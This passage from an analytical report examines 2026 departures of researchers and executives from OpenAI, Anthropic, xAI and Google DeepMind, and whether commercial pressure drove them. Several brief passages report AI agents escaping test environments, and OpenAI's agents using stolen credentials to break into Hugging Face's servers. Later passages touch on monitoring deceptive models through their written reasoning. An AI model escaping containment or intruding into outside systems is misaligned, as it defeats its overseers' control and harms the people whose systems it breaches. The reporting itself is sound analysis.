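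Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow these rules but doubted that later ones would, because OpenAI was building an "economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2026). She cited Facebook as a precedent, since it had once promised users control of their data and a vote on policy changes. In the part of her essay reprinted by DT Next, an Indian news site, she wrote that Facebook dropped the votes, and that the Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes advertised as giving users more control had made private information public. She blamed an advertising model that rewarded engagement above all else.

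Hitzig cited reports that OpenAI was already trying to increase its number of daily users, probably by making the model more flattering, before it had sold any advertisements. This makes the danger more believable, but it also complicates her argument, because it means advertising did not create the danger. A subscription business also wants users to come back, so her claim is best understood as being that advertising makes an existing temptation more profitable.

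Defenders of advertising also point out that it funds access for people who can't afford a subscription. Hitzig took this seriously and suggested other ways to fund that access or limit the risk. Businesses that profit from AI could subsidise free users. OpenAI could also keep advertising but replace promises it can revise with rules that others enforce. An independent body could have binding power over the use of personal data, or users could control their data through a trust or cooperative.

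In August 2026, it was still too early to say whether her prediction had come true. By July, 42 state attorneys general had begun investigating OpenAI and had demanded information about its advertising and use of data, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The investigation may produce documents that could help test her argument.

Hitzig's essay gives much stronger evidence about the commercial decision than about research. She wrote that OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer, but she did not name any project it had cancelled or paper it had held back.

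### Kalinowski and the Pentagon contract

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics and hardware at OpenAI, resigned on 7 March 2026 over the company's agreement to supply AI to the US Defense Department. OpenAI had announced the agreement during the department's dispute with Anthropic. Kalinowski supported a role for AI in national security, but objected that OpenAI had rushed the announcement before defining the safeguards. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

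Kalinowski named the decision she objected to and explained exactly what she thought was wrong with how OpenAI had made it, which few departing leaders do. But she called it a governance problem and did not claim that robotics or any other research had suffered. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* lists objections to the military contract and frustration with the focus on ChatGPT in the same paragraph as reasons people were leaving. These are separate complaints, and Kalinowski's account is evidence only of the first.

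### The mission alignment team

In early 2026 OpenAI closed its mission alignment team and moved its seven members to other groups, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported. Joshua Achiam, who had led the team since Altman created it in September 2024, became the company's "chief futurist" on 11 February. His new job was to study how AI would change society.

The name of OpenAI's mission alignment team makes its closure sound worse for research than it was. According to Data Phoenix, the team's task was to explain OpenAI's mission and the effects of AI to staff and the public, and to help keep the company's conduct consistent with that mission. Some reports took "alignment" in its technical sense and treated the team as a research group. The Next Web called it the successor to the superalignment team, and the TechCrunch article *OpenAI disbands mission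 alignment team* illustrated the team's purpose with a job advertisement for researchers who make models follow human intentions.

OpenAI called the closure a routine reorganisation. That is plausible, because the team had only seven people, its leader stayed, and its members all had other posts. If the team did help hold OpenAI to its mission, closing it removed one source of internal criticism, though a team that small, reporting to the chief executive, had probably not stopped many launches. The closure provides almost no evidence about technical safety research.

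### The summer safety and policy exits

Four people with senior experience in safety or policy left OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) groups three of these exits with departures on the business side from a single week in August, but Achiam and Johannes Heidecke had announced theirs a month earlier.

| Name | Post at OpenAI | Date | Who took over |
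|---|---|---|---|
| Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist, formerly head of mission alignment | Announced by 8 July, last day 24 July | Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, leads related work |
| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems since 2024 | Reported on 10 July | Saachi Jain, at first as interim head |
| Sandhini Agarwal | Former leader of AI safety teams | July | Not reported |
| Chloé Bakalar | Head of ethics since August 2025 | End of July, reported on 10 August | Nobody by 11 August |

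None of the press reports quotes any of the four blaming products or revenue. Achiam joined OpenAI as a 25-year-old intern and stayed almost nine years, according to iFeng's *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (2026). He testified for the company in Musk's lawsuit two months before he left, so it seems unlikely that he quit in protest.

Bakalar, previously Meta's chief ethicist, left without an announcement and declined to comment. At OpenAI, Bakalar had worked on the ethics of model development, how people interact with AI, and the debate about machine consciousness. iFeng's *OpenAI模型安全引发担忧 AI伦理负责人离职* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, cites a person who said Bakalar had been the company's only full-time ethicist. OpenAI replied that ethics was not the job of one person or team and that many teams dealt with it, according to Sina's *Open AI首席AI伦理官入职未满一年离职* (2026). The reply may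 be true, but unlike a count of ethicists, it is hard to check because it is consistent with almost any amount of work on ethics.

Heidecke's exit is the most informative of the four because Maxwell Zeff of Wired obtained a memo that Chen wrote at the time. It describes a reorganisation in which the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose job grew to cover both research and safety. Chen justified the change by saying that OpenAI had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before", because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and the time between releases had shrunk greatly.

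A senior executive told colleagues that faster releases had made safety work harder to organise, and that account deserves more weight than an outsider's guess about why Heidecke left. Chen presented the merger as the solution, since safety staff who work beside researchers can influence a model before most decisions about it are final. Critics answered that a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence to delay a launch. Both effects are likely, and which matters more depends on whether Glaese is able and willing to stop a release. Heidecke may have disliked losing his separate organisation, or he may just have been ready to leave after five years at the company.

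OpenAI then reorganised Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among existing teams. On 18 August a spokesperson denied that OpenAI had disbanded it and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. In both accounts, different people now lead the work on different risks, but the accounts differ on whether they still form a team.

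The timing looked bad because OpenAI's models had recently escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. But in early August, after the change, OpenAI slowed development of its next model, Astra, to tighten its safety controls, so safety concerns could still delay a valuable product under the new arrangement. Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, stayed at OpenAI and moved to work on the risks of AI that improves itself. His arrival shows that safety specialists were not all moving from OpenAI to Anthropic.

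Four such exits in one month could be a coincidence, but that is not especially likely. In the earlier example of a lab with 40 technical leaders, a month with four or more exits would occur in only about 2% of years if yearly turnover were 15%, and in about one year out of six if it were 29%. These four all worked on safety or policy, which makes coincidence less likely, and the reorganisations are the obvious candidates for a shared cause. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* sensibly cautions that there is no evidence of a common disagreement.

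Along with safety staff, business executives were leaving OpenAI, including its chief revenue officer and its former chief operating officer. One of Axios' sources described these exits as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders before a stock market listing. Barret Zoph, who had returned to OpenAI in January, left again in June after running sales to businesses.

### Mrinank Sharma's letter from Anthropic

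Mrinank Sharma led a team at Anthropic that researched safeguards against misuse. On 9 February 2026, the day Hitzig resigned, he posted a letter to his colleagues announcing that he was leaving. The letter spread widely, mainly because he wrote in it that the world was in peril.

The full sentence is broader than most headlines suggested. Sharma wrote that the danger came from AI and biological weapons, but also from a whole series of connected crises. He added that humanity would soon have to become wiser as quickly as it became more powerful, or suffer for it. Futurism read the letter as raising concerns about the safety of Anthropic's technology, but also complained that it was "painfully devoid of specifics", which undermines that reading.

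One passage does concern Anthropic. Sharma said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, in society as a whole, and in the organisation, where people constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not mention revenue, a product, a deadline or a customer, although commercial pressure is a natural reading given how fast Anthropic was growing. He also included himself and everyone else, which made the statement less of an accusation and general enough to apply to a hospital or a university.

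Much of the letter is friendly to Anthropic. Sharma was proud of his work there on chatbots that flatter their users and on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and he praised his colleagues. He planned to write, and perhaps to study poetry. He wasn't joining a competitor or raising money, which suggests he meant what he said, but he still left out important detail. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his research and that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its safeguards as a whole.

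Fifteen days later, on 24 February, Anthropic made a decision that seemed to fit the letter. It published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it follows when its models gain dangerous capabilities. In the original 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the safeguards it had ready. The new version no longer commits Anthropic to do so regardless of what others do. It separates the precautions Anthropic will take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and requires regular public reports on risk.

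Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace. Critics could reply that Anthropic's old promise was valuable because it did not depend on competitors, and that almost any lab could use the same argument to drop almost any precaution.

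Sharma may have known about the revision when he wrote his letter. Companies don't rewrite such a policy in two weeks, and someone in his position could well have seen a draft. But he did not mention it, and people who later connected the two were relying on the dates. The policy is far better evidence of competitive pressure on safety than the letter. Anyone can compare the old and new rules, which Anthropic published, and one of its founders named competition as a reason for the change. But the revision concerns what Anthropic will do when a model is dangerous, and is little evidence of how much safety research the company pays for.

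### xAI loses its founders

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with eleven other people, most of them researchers. His rocket company, SpaceX, acquired it on 2 February 2026. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced the following week that they were leaving, and news reports said that half of xAI's twelve founders had gone.

| Co-founder | Left | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | 2024 | Returned to OpenAI |
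| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | Joined a start-up working on AI for mathematics |
| Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | To invest in start-ups and support AI safety research |
| Greg Yang | January 2026 | Lyme disease |
| Tony Wu | February 2026 | Ready for a new chapter |
| Jimmy Ba | February 2026 | To reconsider the bigger picture |
| Toby Pohlen | February 2026 | None reported |
| Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang | March 2026 | Musk's dissatisfaction with xAI's coding tools |
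| Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen | March 2026 | None reported |

Six exits were less remarkable than the headlines implied. At a turnover of 29% a year, someone who joined in July 2023 had about a 59% chance of leaving by February 2026, so six or seven of the eleven would be expected to leave. But Business Insider reported in late March that the last of the remaining five had left. At the same turnover, the chance that all five would independently leave within seven weeks is less than one in a million.

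Musk's reorganisation probably caused these departures from xAI. Wu and Ba wrote warm farewells, but Musk said he had restructured the company to work faster, which had required parting with some people. The Financial Times reported in March that he was pushing out more founders because xAI's coding tools lagged behind competitors'. If that is right, commercial pressure did drive scientists out of xAI, but they were dismissed for falling behind in a product race rather than resigning to protect research.

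The merger may have made leaving easier too, because it gave the founders shares in a company that was preparing to go public. Neither Wu nor Ba mentioned safety. Babuschkin wanted to support safety research, but he left six months before the merger and did not accuse xAI of neglecting it. No founder has publicly identified a line of research that xAI dropped.

### How directly each case connects commerce to research

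One of these exits shows that commercial pressure made a lab lose research only if the lab made a commercial decision and the loss followed from it. The table ranks the cases by how well the evidence connects the decision to the loss.

| Rank | Case | Commercial decision | Loss to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tworek | Priority for the models behind ChatGPT | Continuous learning, at the scale he wanted |
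| 2 | Cunningham | Protecting the company's image | Impartial economic research, but no named paper |
| 3 | Heidecke | Faster releases | Possibly the independence of safety teams |
| 4 | Hitzig | Advertising in ChatGPT | Her research questions, but no named project |
| 5 | Vallone | Possibly keeping users engaged | None shown |
| 6 | xAI's founders | Competition in coding tools | None identified |
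| 7 | Kalinowski | The Pentagon contract | None claimed |
| 8 | Sharma | None named | None named |
| 9 | Achiam, Agarwal and Bakalar | None named | None shown |

Tworek's departure ranks first as evidence of commercial pressure, although Pachocki's scientific objection is a serious alternative explanation. Tworek asked for resources for a particular subject, OpenAI refused, and other employees described similar refusals during the same months. Cunningham's departure would rank higher if a draft surfaced that OpenAI had suppressed for making AI look bad. Without Chen's memo, Heidecke's would rank at the bottom with the other three.

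The order has little to do with how much attention each case received. Sharma's letter and Hitzig's essay reached far more people than Tworek's stand-off with Pachocki, which outsiders know about mainly because people close to him talked to a newspaper.

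## 2023 to August 2026: publication limits and departures at Google DeepMind

Outsiders know mainly from anonymous employees that OpenAI refused requests for compute. Google DeepMind's shift towards products is easier to document, because Google announced a merger to speed up its AI work and DeepMind acknowledged changing its publishing rules. DeepMind's best-known departures came in the summer of 2026, more than a year after the strictest of those rules, and are harder to connect to the rules.

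### Two research groups become one

Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014. One person told Sifted that "the early premise was that you'd only be researching". In 2022 DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, ahead of Microsoft and Stanford. By then it was already earning money from services to other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and had been profitable since 2020.

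Two of the founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had tried to make the lab independent of Google again. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on a book by Sebastian Mallaby, they persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion to the effort. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree, but it refused. Hassabis told Mallaby that he then decided to build trust inside the company so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety question came up.

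In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told staff they needed "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution". A vice-president of product joined his leadership team, and a new scientific board was to oversee the direction of research.

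The merger could have helped research, because large experiments need a lot of chips and two groups in one company can easily waste them by doing the same work twice. The merger's effect depended on how the new unit divided its resources. By 2025, teams working on Gemini had more access to resources than research teams, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

### Geoffrey Hinton's exit

Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google became public eleven days after the company announced the merger. Hinton had helped develop the methods used to train neural networks and had worked at Google for ten years. He immediately began warning about the dangers of AI, so people often count his exit as a protest against Google.

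On the day the news broke, Hinton wrote on Twitter that he had left Google so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how his words would affect the company. He said that he had not left to criticise Google, and that it had acted very responsibly. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* also notes that he left to speak freely about the risks.

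Hinton's exit is therefore evidence that a famous scientist can feel constrained by a company's interests even when he approves of its conduct, but not that Google had neglected safety or cut his research. He criticised Google in 2025, after it dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons, but that was two years after he left and cannot explain his departure.

### Papers that had to wait

Google began limiting publication before the merger. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, citing the Washington Post, reports that from early 2023 researchers could release AI papers only after Google had had a chance to use the findings in its products. Google made the rule partly because it worried that its own papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT.

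That rule lifted the restriction once the product was ready, so its motive was clearly to protect a commercial lead. At about the same time, Ilya Sutskever defended secrecy at OpenAI on the grounds that AGI would be too powerful to share. A worry about misuse would not explain Google's rule, because putting a discovery into a product does not make the paper any safer to publish.

In April 2025, the Financial Times cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists in reporting that the lab had much stricter controls on publishing research. Researchers now needed several approvals to publish a paper. Managers could hold a paper back for six months if they considered its subject strategically important to generative AI, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). They refused to release some papers at all.

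The review held back three kinds of paper for different reasons. Some contained methods that competitors could copy. Others compared Gemini unfavorably with rival models. DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. ITdaily reports that in some of these cases the company feared seeming hostile.

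Delaying a paper on a valuable method is ordinary business practice, and it does limited harm to science if the paper eventually appears. Many journals take six months to review a submission. But new models now come out every few months, so a method may be out of date by the time other researchers can test it.

Suppressing unflattering comparisons does more harm, because it distorts the overall impression that published papers give. Suppose researchers run ten fair comparisons, and Gemini wins five and loses five. If managers block four of the five losses, readers see five wins and one loss, and conclude that Gemini wins 83% of the time. That conclusion would be wrong even if every published paper were accurate. In 2020, Google had already asked authors to avoid a negative tone about its technology, so this part of the policy was a stricter version of an existing practice.

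One DeepMind researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now", according to the same Financial Times report, as relayed by Márquez in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Google would have reason to hesitate, since OpenAI used the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, to build the product that threatened Google's search business.

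Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, went further in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), saying she found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. Her argument is less convincing, because the reported embargo was aimed at generative AI, and a paper on proteins reveals little about Gemini.

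DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research and had to balance this against its strategic and competitive interests. It did not deny that the policy had changed. This reply and the testimony of people who still worked there make the embargo some of the best evidence of commercial pressure at any lab.

It is harder to say how many people left because of the publication limits. One scientist called a ban on publishing "a career killer", and ITdaily reports that the rules directly caused some departures, as one would expect from Stern's study of biologists. But the people who left are anonymous, so nobody can check where they went or what they gave up.

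Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its safety report on the model, whereas the 2023 rule had required papers to wait until the product was out. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers had accused the company of breaking its safety pledges because the report came late.

### Chips for researchers and for customers

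Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor-processing units (TPUs), and rents them to other companies through its cloud business. *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Star in May 2026, said that DeepMind's researchers sometimes felt they were losing out to paying customers. Access to chips influenced which projects they chose, which leaders they allied with and how fast they worked.

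Oren Etzioni, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington, said that "inside Google, every TPU has three suitors". The three are research, Google's own products and the cloud business. He thought a speculative project was in a difficult position when it competed with a paying customer.

Now that Google rents out its chips, managers can no longer ignore the revenue it gives up by using them for research. If Google can rent out a chip for $3 an hour, giving 10,000 of them to a research team for 30 days means giving up $21.6 million in sales. The team has to argue that an experiment which may fail is worth that much. That argument had become harder to win by July 2026, because Google's spending on data centres had pushed its free cash flow below zero for the first time since it went public in 2004, while its cloud revenue had grown 82% in a year.

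Some of Google's chip customers were also its competitors. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* summarises a CNBC report that researchers were frustrated to see Google sell TPUs to Anthropic, a company they were supposed to beat. Google planned years ahead how to divide its chips, but one source said priorities could change with little notice. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* argues that this conflict was leading researchers to leave.

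In response, Google told Bloomberg that it had a "rigorous, ongoing process" for allocating compute. Pichai later said that DeepMind's frontier research had first claim on capacity, which could mean that the complaints were exaggerated or that Google had acted on them. It is also unclear from his statement how much of that capacity is used for anything other than the next Gemini.

### The summer of 2026

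Several disputes at DeepMind came to a head within a few months.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Google agrees to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks |
| May | Google presents Gemini 3.5 Pro and promises it for June; DeepMind staff in London seek union recognition |
| June | Gemini 3.5 Pro misses its date; Noam Shazeer leaves for OpenAI and John Jumper for Anthropic; Alex Turner resigns |
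| July | Gemini 3.5 Pro misses a second date; the Financial Times reports that DeepMind has disbanded the AlphaFold team |
| 5 August | Hassabis gives up the post of chief executive; Jeff Dean and three colleagues leave to found Discovery Loop |

Gemini 3.5 Pro had still not been released in early September, when, according to a Fortune headline, Google had released four smaller models in 106 days. The fullest account of the delay is *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* of DeepMind (Nolan, 2026), which draws on interviews with three current employees and one former one. Three engineers blamed the company's failure to prioritize coding. One said that in 2025 Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while its rivals built models that could program and carry out long tasks.

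If that engineer is right, commercial pressure damaged the product as well as the research, because Google focused on its existing business and missed one that was about to become important. Google acknowledged that it needed to improve at coding and said its teams were working on it.

*Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google lost two of its best-known scientists within a week in June 2026. One of them, Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, had left once before because Google would not launch his chatbot. Google brought him back in 2024 in a deal that paid his start-up, Character.AI, about $2.7 billion. That sum also covered a licence to the start-up's technology, but Google clearly wanted him badly. He left again less than two years later. His earlier complaint that Google was too cautious can hardly explain the second departure, because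 by then Google was releasing models every few weeks.

Jumper had spent nearly nine years at DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold. Two other AlphaFold veterans, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* relays the 29 July report that DeepMind had disbanded the AlphaFold team.

The order of these events allows two explanations. Jumper and his colleagues may have left because they knew that DeepMind was moving away from large projects with a single scientific goal, or DeepMind may have broken up the team because it had lost its leaders. The date of the internal decision would help show which explanation is right, but only the date of the newspaper report is public. In either case, Jumper chose a company whose main business is a language model, so he probably wasn't trying to avoid language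 models.

### Hassabis steps back and Dean leaves

On 5 August Google announced that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He would continue to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the lab as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis made their messages to staff public in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. In his message, Hassabis called DeepMind "the AI engine room of Google" and wrote that AGI was close and that he wanted time "to focus on the big picture".

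Hassabis did not leave Google, so he does not belong on a list of departures. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with his thinking who said nobody had forced him out. He had been handing Gemini over to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year and got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. According to The Information, the announcement changed little because Kavukcuoglu already ran the lab day to day.

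Those accounts may come from people who wanted the change to look smooth, but they match a complaint from Hassabis's critics. One engineer told Nolan he had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office. Google disputed that Hassabis was absent. If the accounts are right, the merger turned Hassabis's job from a scientist's into a product executive's, and he gradually stopped doing it. That would be a mild effect of commercial pressure, though Isomorphic is also a business.

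Dean left Google after 27 years, having co-founded Google Brain and become the company's chief scientist. He left with Sanjay Ghemawat, who had built much of Google's early search infrastructure with him; Quoc Le, another founder of Google Brain; and Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president at DeepMind. Dean and Vinyals had both co-led Gemini, according to *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026). Counting Shazeer, three of Gemini's leaders left in less than two months.

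Their company, Discovery Loop, aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. It is a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic. Dean told the New York Times that its founders "might make decisions that are not necessarily in the company's" purest financial interests (quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*). He meant that a public company such as Google has less freedom to do this.

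Of the four, Dean came closest to blaming commerce, but his comment was mild. He was describing what the new company could do, and he did not name a project that Google had refused. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Google also became a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its cloud computing. Pichai added that the two companies would work together on machine learning software.

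Companies rarely invest in someone who has left in anger, so Google's investment is good evidence that the separation was friendly. It also limits Discovery Loop's independence. The founders have left an employer that wanted products, but their investor also sells them their chips, which they will eventually have to pay for. Google gets a share of any success and keeps four respected engineers from joining a rival.

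### Alex Turner and the Pentagon contract

Alex Turner, a research scientist on DeepMind's safety team, left for a reason largely unrelated to Gemini's progress. In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, Google had promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It withdrew that promise in February 2025. A year later, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products.

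Turner wrote in an essay that his campaign began in January 2026, after federal agents shot and killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies within the department responsible. He soon turned to the military negotiations. Google had ignored petitions before, and he thought it would not care if 100 ordinary engineers resigned, but that a few people it could not easily replace might be able to stop a deal by threatening to leave.

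Turner settled on Dean, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner preferred to rely on one person because a group would be easier to break up. If Google offered large bonuses to a few members, the rest would no longer know who was still committed, and nobody would want to resign alone. Several senior employees told Turner that they would support Dean if he acted.

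About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to stop any deal without limits on weapons and surveillance. Dean and Turner signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported that the Google signatures added to some officials' doubts about relying on the company.

Turner then spent his holidays writing a 25-page proposal. Under the proposal, Google's AI would not select and attack targets without appropriate human control, and nobody could use it to build profiles of people not already under investigation. A seven-member board appointed by the chief scientist would review contracts. Google could overrule the board, but its AI staff would learn of this in a yearly report.

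Dean met Turner for lunch in March and did not take up the suggestion that he head the board. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal, and they passed Turner on to members of their teams, who told him to expect an answer in months. Google signed the contract in April. According to press reports, it says that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions. Turner resigned in June with no other job lined up and turned down an approach from OpenAI.

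Turner seems sincere, since he gave up his salary and did not join a competitor. He also published the proposal, so readers can judge whether it was reasonable. He admits that the private conversations are harder to check. He infers that Dean never threatened to quit, because he thinks such a threat would have won at least one binding condition. That is plausible, but Dean may have threatened to quit and still not won any.

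Dean's exit in August is a rough test of the plan. Turner had expected the loss of Dean to leave Gemini in a shambles. When Dean left, Google invested in his new company. Albergotti reports that Dean had few people working under him, and The Information heard that he had become less central to Gemini. Alphabet's shares fell 4% to 5% that day, though investors were also reacting to the news about Hassabis. Dean probably had less leverage than Turner thought, at least by the summer. Dean did not connect his departure to the Pentagon, so it should not count as late support for Turner either.

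Turner objected to one of Google's customers. He did not claim that Google had taken chips from his team, blocked a paper or cancelled a safety project, so his essay is consistent with DeepMind's research being in excellent health. The contract is evidence that Google would relax an ethical rule under pressure. That pressure was political as well as commercial, since the government had just shown what it could do to a company that refused.

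One of Turner's arguments does connect the customer to safety research. One way to catch a deceptive model is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. Google's staff cannot see that reasoning on a classified network, and Turner doubted that the military would have people trained to check it. The research could be well funded and still go unused in one of the places where a failure would do the most harm.

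Google's managers told staff that supplying its commercial models on standard terms was a responsible way to support national security. Hassabis had defended the change to the principles by arguing that the world had become more dangerous and that any project's benefits still had to substantially outweigh its harm. Google's internal review sometimes stopped military work. According to Bloomberg, in February 2026 the company withdrew from a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of resources.

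### Comparing the explanations

Current and former employees have given at least five reasons for the departures: less freedom to do research, frustration at falling behind, exhaustion, money and the Pentagon contract. Where people went next helps to tell these reasons apart.

Losing the freedom to publish was probably not the main reason for leaving, since most of the well-known researchers who left, like those in Zeki's data, went to companies that also sell language models and keep research secret. Discovery Loop's founders are the exception, but even they spoke more about financial independence than about publishing. The embargo probably matters more to less famous researchers, whose careers depend on their papers, than to Jumper, who does not need another publication to find a job.

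Money and a wish to join the leading companies explain where people went better than publication limits do. Jumper, for example, joined Anthropic about five months before it sold shares to the public. Both motives also fit Nolan's report in August that DeepMind was hiring fewer people for each one who left. The two are hard to tell apart because the companies with the best models also had the most promising shares.

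Opposition to military work could explain a move to Anthropic, the one large lab that had refused the Pentagon's terms, but not Shazeer's move to OpenAI, which had accepted similar terms. The Next Web's *Google's Gemini delay exposes a deeper problem* (2026) reports that several employees told Axios they had resigned over the contract and that it often came up in exit interviews. Turner knew of only one other person who had left because of it, a director of Android security. Many people may have disliked the deal, but not enough to leave. In London it led to a union campaign, which suggests that some opponents preferred to stay and argue.

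Exhaustion is a weaker explanation for a move to a rival, where the hours are unlikely to be shorter, but it may still explain why people were willing to consider a rival's offer. One engineer told Nolan they had worked 60-hour weeks for a long time because there was always a gap to close. Google offered some staff large bonuses to stay, but a bonus does not reduce working hours.

Google denied that low morale was delaying its models or that people were leaving in large numbers over the Pentagon. It said that attrition among its AI staff was lower than a year earlier and that more than 90% of its AI job offers were accepted.

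Google's figures are good evidence against a general exodus, but they provide little information about its most senior researchers. Suppose a lab has 5,000 AI staff and its yearly attrition falls from 10% to 8%. It loses 400 people instead of 500, but the 400 may include three leaders of its main model. The rate of accepted offers has a similar weakness, because recruiters seldom make a formal offer to someone who has already said no.

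Google's managers and its critics also disagreed about whether the August changes would help. One executive told Albergotti that they would speed up AI development because Hassabis had not been focusing on the models by which people judge the company. Three engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California and that DeepMind was losing its independence. Google denied this and said the lab would keep its research autonomy. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, by the analysts Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), gave the gloomiest assessment, describing DeepMind's long-term failure as a short-term gain for Google's cloud business.

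Their pessimism about Gemini looks excessive. In an October comparison, Nathan Lambert still rated Google's best models level with OpenAI's. But Google was already working on Gemini 4 before the reshuffle, so later results cannot show whether the new management deserves the credit.

The executive and the engineers may both be right. Kavukcuoglu told staff that his "primary focus" was a clear path to delivering the plans for Gemini. A lab with one leader and one main goal should be able to build Gemini faster, but it will also have fewer senior people with a reason to protect projects that do not contribute to it.

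## September to December 2026: resignations over speed and safety culture

In the autumn of 2026, people who left Anthropic and OpenAI objected to how fast both companies were working. Earlier leavers who complained had often lost something specific, such as chips, a paper or a project.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Anthropic filed confidentially in June for a stock market listing that could value it at almost $2 trillion. It went public in November. OpenAI was preparing its own listing, reportedly at more than $1 trillion. Over the summer, about a week apart, both companies had also announced that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems. In the most serious incident, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers.

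### The pacing letter

After the Hugging Face attack in July, more than 1,100 employees of leading labs signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. Nolan reports more than 1,300 signatures.

The signers wanted the government's help because a lab that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals. If every lab has to slow down, none falls behind. The letter is therefore good evidence that many people inside the labs, including some who set the pace, thought competition was making the labs go faster than was wise. It is weaker evidence of what they would give up to change this, because signing required little of them and they were asking someone else to act.

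Pachocki repeated the point on 6 September, when he wrote that it was risky to race towards AI that builds improved versions of itself. He favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Two days later, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model.

### Jacob Coxon's charge

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then, from May 2026, at Anthropic, which he had considered the more cautious of the two. He was a capabilities researcher, working to make models more powerful, and did not run a lab or a safety team.

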